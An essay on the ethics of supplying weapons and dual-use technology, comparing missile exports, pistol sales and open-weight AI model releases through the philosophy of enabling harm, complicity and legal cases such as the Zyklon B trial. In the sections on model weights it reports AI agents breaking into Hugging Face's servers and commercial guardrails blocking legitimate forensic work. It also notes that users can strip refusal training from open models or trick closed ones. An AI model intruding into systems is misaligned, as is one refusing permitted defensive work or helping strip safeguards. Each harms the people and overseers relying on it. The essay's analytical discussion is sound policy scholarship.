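# The Ethics of Supplying Weapons and Dual-Use Technology When Lethal Misuse Is Foreseeable

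## What a supplier does, knows and controls

The ethics of weapons supply deals with people, firms and states that provide the means for others to kill. It has traditionally focused on the arms trade, but much the same questions arise for companies that sell guns to the public and, more recently, for companies that publish powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models for anyone to download. A supplier here is anyone who sells, gives away or publishes a capability that others use. Typically, the supplier does not want anyone murdered but knows, or could easily find out, that some of what it provides will help somebody kill wrongfully.

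### Three suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer asks its government for permission to export 200 guided missiles to the air force of a friendly country at war. The officials who grant the licence know who the buyer is, which aircraft will carry the missiles, and roughly who will be in the areas attacked. They have also read reports that several strikes in the air force's last campaign hit apartment blocks.

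Suppose next that a firm makes pistols and sells 100,000 of them a year through ordinary gun shops. Most buyers will shoot at paper targets or keep the gun in a drawer, but a few will murder someone. The firm has never met its customers, and it cannot tell from its sales records which of them will commit murder.

The AI case is real. In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights are the numbers that make the model work. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* mentions two commercial conditions: companies that earn large sums by hosting the model for others must sign an agreement with Moonshot,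 and very successful products must display the model's name. Moonshot has no list of the people who hold the files and cannot make one, since anyone who downloads them may pass them on.

A model like this is dual-use technology, meaning that it has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. (Export-control law often uses the phrase more narrowly, for goods with civilian and military applications.) Often both uses draw on the same skill. Hugging Face itself ran into this problem when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into its servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but the guardrails on leading commercial models blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face then turned to openly published models, which did the job. Taking malicious code apart helps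 both defenders and attackers, so a supplier that withholds the skill from attackers may also withhold it from defenders. Pistols raise a similar difficulty, since a robber and a shopkeeper defending against one can use the same gun.

### What the supplier knows

The officials in the missile case know that this particular user will kill, since the missiles are made for that, and if the war is just, much of the killing may be just too. They don't know how many of the strikes will be wrongful. The pistol firm can be almost certain how many murders will be committed with its pistols, but it doesn't know which users will commit them.

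The difference affects how each supplier can act on what it knows. Officials who distrust the air force can refuse that customer and keep supplying others. The pistol firm has no particular customer to refuse, so it can either change the terms for everyone, by dropping careless shops or redesigning the gun, or stop selling.

Like the pistol firm, the AI developer does not know its users, but it has less evidence of likely misuse, because a new model has no record comparable to the counts of shootings that police forces have kept for decades. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out in its report on open models that most research on what models can do uses models already released, so evidence of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions might appear only after release. A developer can test its model beforehand, but such tests measure what the model can do for a user,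 not how many users will want it to do that.

Moral philosophers and lawyers also sort harms by their place in the supplier's thinking. A harm is *intended* if the supplier aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. One rough test is whether the plan would have failed without the harm. A state that sends missiles so that an ally can destroy an invading tank column intends the deaths of the tank crews, or at least something very close to their deaths. It doesn't intend the death of a farmer whose house stands beside the road, because the plan would still succeed if he were away that day.

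The farmer's death is *foreseen* if the supplier expects deaths of that kind, and *merely foreseeable* if the supplier never considered the matter but a reasonable supplier in its position would have. A pistol firm that has never asked where the police recover its guns may truthfully say that it did not foresee any murders. The murders were still foreseeable, and whether the firm's ignorance excuses it or is itself a fault is debatable. Foreseeable misuse is wrongful use that a reasonable supplier would expect from some of its users, whether or not it can say which.

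Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit malicious use. On one hard cybersecurity benchmark, the published model solves 81 percent of the problems, against 90.5 percent for a version without the restriction. So the company foresaw that some users would attack computers and accepted a somewhat weaker model to make that harder, but this does not show whether it expected anyone to die.

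In all three cases, the supplier enables harm by giving others the means to do it, but does not kill anyone itself. People disagree about whether this makes the supplier complicit in the killings.

### What model weights are

An AI language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly comparing its output with what it should have been and adjusting the weights slightly. Together the weights hold whatever the model has learned, though no one can read that knowledge directly from the file. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights.

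With a closed model, the developer keeps the model file on its own computers, and users send it requests and get answers back. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own machines and change it as they like. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News to think of a model as a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

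"Open weights" is a narrower idea than "open source", although news reports tend to confuse them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or parts of the code, which an outsider would need to rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because someone who wants to run or repurpose the model needs only the weights.

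NTIA describes two arrangements in between. A developer may give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages, checking for problems before each stage. Both let the developer keep some control until the weights are fully published.

### Monitoring, refusing and taking back

A state that has licensed missiles keeps a good deal of influence after the first delivery. It can send inspectors, and it can withhold later shipments, spare parts and technical support if the air force bombs another apartment block. It no longer controls the missiles already in the buyer's warehouse, but each can be used only once. The pistol firm has much less influence. It can choose which shops sell its guns, and in many countries the law requires shops to check buyers. After that, a gun may last for fifty years and change hands a dozen times, though the firm has still supplied only one gun.

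The developer of a closed model is among the suppliers with the most control. It can see what users ask, refuse particular requests, and close accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, said it had banned and reported accounts after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. But Anthropic acted after the misuse had taken place, and NTIA observes that users sometimes trick closed models into giving answers the developer has tried to block.

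A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of its ability to control or monitor how the model is used. A copy costs almost nothing to make and works exactly as well as the original. Hugging Face could delete a model from its site, but everyone who had already downloaded it could go on sharing it. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. The developer can release a safer version later, but it cannot make anyone switch. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer also cannot see how the model is used, because it runs on other people's computers. That privacy is one of the main attractions for a hospital that wants to keep its patients' records to itself.

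Safeguards inside the model do not fill the gap. Developers train most models, including open ones, to refuse dangerous requests, but that training works by adjusting the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again. Özcan and colleagues say that this takes minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version in circulation with the refusals removed. He sells protection against such threats and may be overstating slightly, but CBS News also found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face listed under the usual name for such versions.

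The remaining control is the licence, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that its terms can do much. They mention allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta models whose licence expressly prohibited military use. A state that exports missiles can withhold the next shipment if the buyer breaks a promise. A developer lacks that leverage because anyone who has downloaded the model already has everything the developer had to offer.

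How much all this matters depends partly on how good the open models are. At the end of October 2026, the best of them on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were days from release. It scored 46 points, against 58 for the best closed model. The next best open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32; all three are Chinese. Closed models have since pulled further ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lag on its page *Open-weight models*, which puts it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026 and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

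If lags of about that length persist, an ability that only closed models have today will within a year be in downloadable files that nobody can recall. Size slows the spread a little, because a model with trillions of weights will not run on a home computer. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal demands can still have some effect. But this limit is temporary, because smaller models are catching up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

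### Many small harms and one rare catastrophe

The size of the worst outcome also differs. Two hundred missiles can do limited direct damage, although a war that spreads because of them could do far more. One buyer with a pistol can at worst commit a massacre, and the large death tolls from pistols come from many separate killings. The worst case for AI is disputed. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues drew on the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* to describe a broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, with dangers ranging from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. They also said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. Researchers have only partly measured how much lethal harm open release adds to what people could do anyway.

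To compare outcomes as different as these, people often use *expected deaths*. Take each possible outcome, multiply the number of deaths in it by its probability, and add up the results:

expected deaths = (probability₁ × deaths₁) + (probability₂ × deaths₂) + …

Here is the calculation for a year of pistol sales and for a single release of some dangerous technology, with invented numbers for both.

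| | A year of pistol sales | One release |
|---|---|---|
| What might go wrong | Any of 100,000 pistols is used in a murder | One attack succeeds because of the release |
| Probability | 1 in 1,000 for each pistol | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.999 percent |

The two suppliers have the same number of expected deaths, but those deaths are distributed very differently. If the murders are independent, the pistol firm will see between 80 and 120 of them in about nineteen years out of twenty. For the other supplier, either no one dies or ten million people do, so its 100 expected deaths are an average that no actual year can match. It will almost certainly see no deaths, and will feel that events have proved it right.

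The estimate for pistols is also more trustworthy than the one for the catastrophe. Anyone can check the pistol figure against police records, and a government that dislikes the result can change the law before next year's sales. There are no records for the catastrophe, and it is very easy to misjudge a probability this small. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths are 1,000. A risk that seems negligible to one supplier also adds up across an industry. If a thousand independent releases each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes ten million deaths is about 1 percent.

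The sum of expected deaths above counts an aggressor shot in self-defence the same as a murdered bystander. It leaves out the lives that the same technology saves, which would have to be added up separately. It also doesn't settle whether 100 nearly certain deaths are as bad as a tiny chance of ten million. Some people think they are, and others think the tiny chance is much worse.

The disagreements about supply come down to three questions. When, if ever, is it permissible to supply something that will foreseeably help people kill wrongfully? What does consistency require of people who accept one such supply and condemn another, such as those who would arm one government but not its neighbour, or who tolerate pistol sales but want to forbid publishing model weights? Can a developer justify releasing a powerful model openly when it will not know who uses the model and can never take it back?

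## The view that suppliers share responsibility for killings they knowingly make possible

One view is that anyone who knowingly gives a killer the means to kill shares responsibility for the deaths. On this view, the killer is still fully responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves.

The case for this view starts from a sale that almost nobody would defend. A man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to stab his wife and asks for a sharp knife. The shopkeeper does not want her to die, but he wants the money, so he sells the knife. If the man kills her, most people will blame the shopkeeper for his part in her death. On this view, an arms firm that has read about its customer's massacres and ships the next order anyway is also to blame. The firm is further away, its paperwork is in order, and it does not know the victims' names, but the shopkeeper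 would be no less to blame if he had posted the knife abroad, with a valid licence, to a man whose wife he had never heard of.

The victims also have a complaint against the supplier that they don't have against people who merely failed to help them. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, who worked out much of the detail of this view, call it "giving rise to cost". As Barry (2019) explains in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, a person gives rise to cost if an innocent victim would have been spared had that person been absent. A bystander who sends no help leaves the victims no worse off than if he had never existed. Without the supplier, they might still be alive. (The complaint is weaker if another supplier would have filled the order, which is a separate problem.)

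Barry uses "responsibility" to mean a moral reason that is hard to override. Before the sale, the supplier cannot justify going ahead by pointing to lost profit, and even good results elsewhere may not be enough. After the sale, a supplier that went ahead must accept significant costs to put right the harm it contributed to. Neither demand is absolute. Barry accepts that people may sometimes be justified in contributing to a harm, but he thinks they can still owe the victims compensation.

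### Doing, allowing and enabling

Moral philosophers have traditionally distinguished doing harm from allowing it, and most people think doing harm is harder to justify. It is wrong to break a stranger's arm to save your own, but permissible to let a stranger's arm be broken if you would lose yours by preventing it. It is not obvious which category a supplier belongs in, since a supplier neither shoots anyone nor merely stands by.

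Barry and Øverland add a third category in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). The usual examples involve a cart on a hill and a man called Tom sitting at the bottom.

- **Doing harm:** John pushes the cart, which rolls down the hill and injures Tom.
- **Allowing harm:** The cart is already rolling. John could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but he doesn't.
- **Enabling harm:** The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. John takes the rock away.

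Barry and Øverland sort the cases by two tests, which are whether something John did, rather than something he failed to do, connects him to the injury, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from his action to the injury. Pushing the cart passes both tests and standing by passes neither. Taking away the rock passes only the first, because John never touches the cart. Barry and Øverland also think people are morally required to give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

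Barry's example of enabling is a rich country that sells weapons to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people. The country contributes to the harm by knowingly providing the means, which he calls "a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm". One plausible reason is that the weapons give a violent ruler a power he did not have, whereas removing a rock from a cart's path only lets the cart continue as it was.

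### Is enabling worse than allowing?

In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, Rickless (2011) argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. If he is right and arms suppliers are enablers in his sense, a firm that arms a dictator acts no worse, other things being equal, than people who could have stopped him and did not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the cases on which the argument rests. In one, a doctor has just put a patient on a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. This looks much more like letting the patient die than killing him, even though the doctor removed what was keeping him alive. In another case, a man jumps from a burning building towards a safety net, and his enemy pulls the net away. That looks like murder, but Rickless thinks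 the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. If a passer-by moves the same net to catch five other people, he says, the passer-by merely allows the one man to die.

*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (*Utilitas*, 2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. It appeals partly to cases of self-defence and partly to cases in which people act on a reasonable belief that some obstacle to harm will stay in place. In the cart example, Tom could surely use more force to stop John from taking away the rock than to make him fetch one. The point about reliance applies well to weapons. Suppose that families stay in a border village because the militia in the hills has no artillery. A dealer who sells the militia artillery takes away something the families had reasonably relied on for their safety, while someone who merely fails to evacuate them does not.

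Fiona Woollard (2019) criticises Barry and Øverland for treating all removals of obstacles alike. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, she imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car that would stop it. Bob has a snake bite and will die unless he drives the car to hospital at once. Woollard thinks Bob may take the car if it is his own but not if it is Victor's. On her view, he would be doing harm if he took Victor's car but only allowing it if he took his own, although she thinks that allowing harm through an action is still morally different from allowing it by doing nothing. Barry replies that ownership affects how bad an act of enabling is, but not whether it counts as enabling.

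Bob's ownership of the car matters because Victor is using it as a shield, and Bob is entitled to take it back. This reasoning does not excuse a supplier for selling weapons it owned, because the villagers are not asking to use the dealer's artillery, only that he not send it to the militia.

Woollard also finds the idea of a "complete causal process" unclear. Barry and Øverland explain it in terms of energy, which passes from John to the cart when he pushes it. Woollard points out that an online donation or the passing of a law can also form part of an unbroken sequence of events. Granting an export licence is much like these acts, so on a broader account of such sequences, the official who signs the licence could be more closely connected to the killings than the label "enabler" suggests.

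### Handing someone a weapon

A more basic difficulty in applying this debate to suppliers is that nearly all its cases are about obstacles. Rickless defines enabling as withdrawing an obstacle that would have kept a causal sequence, already under way, from leading to foreseen harm. A state that exports missiles does not obviously do this. Before the shipment, no missile was flying towards the apartment block, and the state did not remove anything that would have stopped one. You could call the air force's lack of missiles the obstacle and its commander's intentions the sequence, but a commander who wants to bomb a town and can't is not much like a cart that is already rolling.

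Rickless treats one case differently because there was no earlier threat. A man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and somebody pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. The trapdoor was keeping the man alive, but Rickless says that pulling the lever starts a new harmful sequence and so counts as doing harm. A weapons supplier does not fit this description perfectly either, since the user starts the attack. Still, even if Rickless is right about respirators and safety nets, that does not make supplying weapons equivalent to letting people die.

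Barry and Øverland's definition is wider and easily covers an arms sale, because the seller acts, the action matters to the outcome, and somebody else does the shooting. But the fact that it covers both the sale and the rock does not show that the two are equally bad. The judgement about weapons has to rest on cases that involve weapons, such as the knife sale.

Human rights advocates use the word "enabler" in a sense closer to the everyday one. The Carnegie Council's *Dealing with Enablers in Mass Atrocities* defines an enabler as a third party that gives the perpetrators of ongoing atrocities practical support, without which the atrocities would not have happened to the same extent. Weapons are the first example it lists. The enabler must also have known, or should have known, about the atrocities and how its support was likely to contribute to them, so a supplier that deliberately avoids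 finding out can still be an enabler.

### How people judge enabling

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether ordinary people recognise enabling harm as a third category. They ran three online experiments, each with 240 participants in the United States. They used the three cart cases and a fourth, Interpose, in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's way. Each case had a culpable version, in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it, and an innocent version, in which he did not know and could not have been expected to.

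Each participant read one version of one case, and thirty people judged each version. In the first experiment, they chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, a new group could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, another group rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom. The table gives the result for the culpable version first and the innocent version second.

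| Case | Chose "doing" (two options) | Chose "enabling" (three options) | Agreement that John should compensate Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| John pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| John blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |
| John removes the rock | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |
| John stands by | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |

The compensation ratings are the most relevant to suppliers. When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for standing by. When he did not know, the rating for removing the rock fell to the level for standing by. Knowledge therefore seems to matter far more for people who enable harm than for people who do it directly. This fits the view that a supplier who knows what will happen is in a very different position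 from one who could not have known.

The evidence for enabling as a separate category is less clear. When John knowingly removed the rock, 37 percent of participants called it enabling, 33 percent doing and 30 percent allowing, a nearly even split among only thirty people. More than half of those who read about John innocently pushing the cart called that enabling, although philosophers treat it as a plain case of doing. Some participants may have used "enabling" to mean that John did it but wasn't to blame.

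The cases also lack a second wrongdoer, since Tom is injured by a cart. The experiments therefore leave out the user's free choice, which matters greatly to those who think the user alone answers for a killing. The experiments could easily be rerun with John selling a knife.

### Complicity and its degrees

Other philosophers begin with the supplier's relationship to the wrongdoer rather than the causal path to the victim. Complicity means sharing responsibility for another's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made any difference. His best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned about as much if any one crew had stayed behind, but each crew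 intended to help burn it.

Kutz's account works well for suppliers who become partners in a war. A contractor that maintains an air force's bombers between raids, and schedules its shifts around them, is participating in the bombing. The account works much less well for the pistol firm, which has no joint project with the murderer and does not know who he is. If complicity always required intentional participation, a supplier could avoid it by selling weapons without joining in its customers' plans.

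Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think people can be complicit without taking part in a joint project, simply by contributing to a wrong when they know, or should know, that they are doing so. Lepora worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, and their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) deals at length with the dilemmas of humanitarian aid. After the Rwandan genocide, for example, aid agencies fed refugee camps that the killers partly controlled, though the agencies plainly did not share the killers' aims. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes the right choice, because refusing would be worse, so it matters how grave the complicity is. They judge that by how bad the wrong is, what the contributor knew, how central the contribution was, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

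The officials in the missile case risk contributing to a very serious wrong, the killing of families in their homes, though this may be a small part of what the missiles do. They have read about the apartment blocks hit in the last campaign, so they cannot plead ignorance, as they perhaps could have before it. Their contribution is also central, because missiles kill people directly. Supplying the same air force with boots or radios would matter less.

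Shared purpose is the factor most in the officials' favour, because they want the air force to stop an invasion and would much prefer that it missed the apartment blocks. This also matters to anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect. On Lepora and Goodin's account, it makes the officials' complicity less grave but does not remove it. Their complicity would become graver if they learned that the air force was hitting the blocks on purpose and renewed the licence anyway. They could reduce it by making each delivery depend on an inspection of the previous month's strikes, although the inspections would come too late to help people already killed.

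The factors give officials a useful list of things to find out, but no exact way of weighing them. Two officials could agree on every fact about the missiles and still disagree about whether to sign.

### Is it wrong to design weapons at all?

John Forge, a philosopher of science, goes further in *Designed to Kill* (2012), arguing that weapons research is itself wrong. He says weapons exist to harm people or destroy things, and that providing the means to harm needs a justification, just as doing harm does. In his view, even a designer whose country is fighting a just war cannot have that justification, because a design is knowledge that remains available after the war. Other governments will copy it, he argues, and the designer can neither foresee nor control what they do with it.

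The Kalashnikov rifle is a good illustration. Mikhail Kalashnikov said that he had designed it to defend his country, after being wounded fighting the German invasion. Since then armies, militias and criminals on several continents have killed with it, often with copies that no Soviet factory made. A firm that sells a batch of rifles can at least ask who the buyer is, and Kalashnikov had no way of asking that about buyers who had not yet been born. (Publishing the weights of an AI model is similar in this respect, though a model is not made for harming people.)

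The obvious objection is that people need weapons to defend themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* notes broad agreement, except among strict pacifists, that killing a culpable attacker can be permissible when it is the only way to save the victim's life. If the victim may use a weapon to do this, it would be odd if nobody had been allowed to make it. If every conscientious engineer refused to work on weapons, less conscientious engineers would still design them, quite possibly for aggressors.

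Forge replies that no weapon is purely defensive. A missile that shoots down bombers can protect a city, but it can also protect an invading army while it shells one. He is right, but this counts less against the designer than his argument requires. If the designer must answer for every wrongful use over the next fifty years, it seems fair to also count the people the design will protect in that time. Nobody can estimate either number well. That uncertainty is a reason for great caution about new kinds of weapon, but it is hard to see how it makes every design wrong, including one that a country under attack urgently needs.

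The reply from defensive need also has limits. It can justify arming people who are defending themselves, and perhaps designing what they need, but it does not justify a dealer selling to anyone who can pay.

### Two suppliers on trial

Courts have had to decide how much a supplier must know before it is guilty of its customer's crimes. A British military court in Hamburg had to decide this in March 1946, when it tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm. *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, describes how the firm arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS was one of its customers and used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. By early 1944 the camp was receiving nearly two tons a month. Prosecutors charged the men with supplying the gas "well knowing" what the SS would use it for.

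A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report by Bruno Tesch, the firm's owner, recording a conversation with senior army officers. According to the bookkeeper, the officers told Tesch that burying the growing numbers of Jews they had shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed using prussic acid, the poison in Zyklon B. The bookkeeper said Tesch had suggested releasing it in a closed space, as was done to kill vermin, and had agreed to train SS men in the method. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her people were being gassed. Tesch denied both accounts.

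Tesch's lawyer also argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if Tesch had known something of its other use. The court convicted him despite this dual-use defence. Zyklon B did have a legitimate use, and the camps did have lice, but that could not excuse a man who knew this customer was using it to kill people.

Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, ran the firm when Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. The prosecution had no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew about the killings, so it asked the court to infer this from his position, since a competent manager would have seen the orders and read the travel reports. The court convicted him too, and both men were hanged. The inference is less secure than the one about Tesch. The defence pointed out that killing people takes much less gas than killing insects, so large orders need not have alarmed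 anyone. A court that infers knowledge from a manager's position can easily end up punishing him for something he should have known but didn't.

Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician, was acquitted. The Judge Advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, the Judge Advocate said, knowing how it was used could not make him guilty. The court did not record its reasons, but the acquittal fits this advice, which limits guilt to people who know of the use and have some control over the supply.

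The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat had considerable control over Iraq's supply of thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Between 1984 and 1988 he bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan and sold it to Saddam Hussein's government, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Other suppliers dropped out, and from 1985 Iraq depended entirely on him. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. In March 1988 a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of civilians.

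In 2007 the Court of Appeal in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to seventeen years in prison. The Dutch Supreme Court later cut the sentence by six months because the case had taken so long. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the appeal judges found that he knew Iraq was making mustard gas from the chemical he supplied. They found he also knew that Iraq was in a long war and had already used such gas, so he was well aware that it would use the gas again in the ordinary course of events. They convicted him even though they assumed he acted purely for money and did not think he wanted anyone gassed.

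The judges acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and some international tribunals have held that an accomplice must know that the killers have this intent. Under Dutch law, it is enough that the accomplice knowingly accepts a reasonable chance of it. The judges did not choose between these standards, because the evidence did not meet even the lower one. Van Anraat knew that his customer would gas people, but the prosecution could not show that he had knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that it intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier can therefore be guilty of complicity in one crime but not another, even when the same shipment was used for both.

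Tesch and van Anraat each had a customer they could name, and the courts found that they knew what that customer was doing. The pistol firm knows roughly how many murders to expect but not who will commit them, so a court is unlikely to find that it knew a particular buyer would kill. A prosecutor has to prove complicity in a particular crime, which means starting from a single sale. Those who hold the moral view can instead judge the firm's decision to make the whole year's sales while expecting roughly that many murders.

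## The view that the user alone answers for the killing

The opposing view is that only the person who freely decides to commit a murder is responsible for it. On this view, a supplier may regret that its product was the weapon, but it does not answer for another adult's choice. Some version of this must be true of steel mills and publishers of road maps, but it is hard to explain why, and to say whether the same explanation applies to suppliers of pistols.

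### A free choice between the sale and the death

The best-known version of this view comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes their principle of voluntary intervention, under which a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The principle applies only if the two were not acting together and the second person either meant to cause the harm or recklessly risked it. Philosophers call the second person's choice intervening agency.

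The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions under which English and American courts treat a later act as breaking the chain of causation. The later actor must have had his own motive, not one the defendant gave him. He must be seriously at fault, which usually means that he intended the harm. He must also have acted without coercion and be a responsible agent, so a shop that sells a pistol to a nine-year-old cannot use the child's free choice as a defence. An ordinary adult murderer meets all these conditions.

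There are good reasons to accept the principle. Suppose a locksmith teaches a class and one of her thirty students later burgles a house. If she shares the blame, she should have treated her students as hazards, even though they were adults who could decide for themselves whether to steal. Everyone who sells or teaches anything useful would have to guard against other people's decisions. The burglar also had the last chance to stop, and the locksmith knew nothing about him that would have justified turning him away.

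Much the same is true of the pistol firm, which can't tell the few customers who will murder from the many who will shoot at targets. But some of the principle's appeal may come from probability. Bazargan-Forward observes that a harm that depends on someone else's decision is usually less likely than one that follows directly from your own act. That is true of a single sale, but over a year of sales the firm can be almost certain that some of its customers will kill.

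The principle is weakest when the buyer has announced a murder. A man who tells the shopkeeper that he is going to stab his wife acts freely, knowingly and from his own motive, so his choice meets every condition on the list. The principle alone would therefore clear the shopkeeper of blame. Criminal lawyers avoid this result by treating complicity as a separate ground of guilt, which does not require the helper to have caused the death. So the principle can establish at most who caused the killing, and others may still be to blame for it.

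Even as a rule about causes, this view has exceptions. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The thief chose freely, but the court made the decorator pay because the reason he should have locked the door was to keep thieves out.

Many philosophers doubt that the principle has a firm basis. Bazargan-Forward quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who relied on it but admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious". Some evidence suggests that it matches ordinary thinking. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's idea that people pick out free choices as causes. But people can see the murderer as the main cause of a death and still blame whoever armed him. Michael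 Zimmerman, who wrote about intervening agents in the 1980s, also denied that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, describes a case that is hard to reconcile with the principle. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent man who believes the death was an accident. So he tells Omar the truth, 80 percent confident that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired a gun with the same chance of success, even though Omar chose freely.

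Few suppliers are like Stringer, because few want anyone dead. Blomberg's argument is about people who intend the other person's act, but he thinks that people who cause it recklessly or negligently can also be to blame, to a lesser degree. That seems about right for suppliers. The user's free choice does not remove the supplier's responsibility, but what the supplier knew and wanted affects how much remains.

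Bazargan-Forward suggests which part of the permissive view can be kept. Suppose a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal uses it to wreck some property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, and he also wrongs the worker by using the worker's mistake for an end the worker would never have accepted. This makes the vandal's conduct worse than the worker's for a reason that does not depend on probabilities, though the worker may still owe the owners compensation. On this account, a pistol firm has a real grievance against customers who use its pistols to commit murder, but the victims may still have a grievance against the firm.

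### Double effect and a million knives

A supplier can also defend itself by saying that it never intended the deaths. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, usually sets four conditions for that defence to work. Suppose a firm sells a million kitchen knives a year and knows from police records that ten of the buyers will each kill someone with theirs.

1. *The act must be permissible in itself, apart from its bad effect.* Selling kitchen knives is ordinary commerce, so the firm passes.
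2. *The person acting must not intend the bad effect.* The firm would be delighted if all ten buyers stuck to vegetables, so it passes again.
3. *The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.* The other buyers can cook dinner whether or not anyone dies, and the firm's profits would barely change if it lost ten customers.
4. *The good effect must be proportionate to the bad one.* Whether the firm passes depends on how much good the knives do and whether it is worth ten lives.

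If the firm sold a garden pesticide instead of knives, and anyone could turn it into nerve gas in a kitchen, the firm might expect ten thousand deaths. Its intentions would be no worse than before. It would still be selling an ordinary product, it would want no one hurt, and it wouldn't need the deaths in order to kill greenfly. Only the proportion of harm to benefit would have changed, so only that could lead us to condemn the sale. For a commercial supplier without malice, the doctrine's verdict therefore depends almost entirely on proportionality, and the lack of intent to harm does very little to justify the sale.

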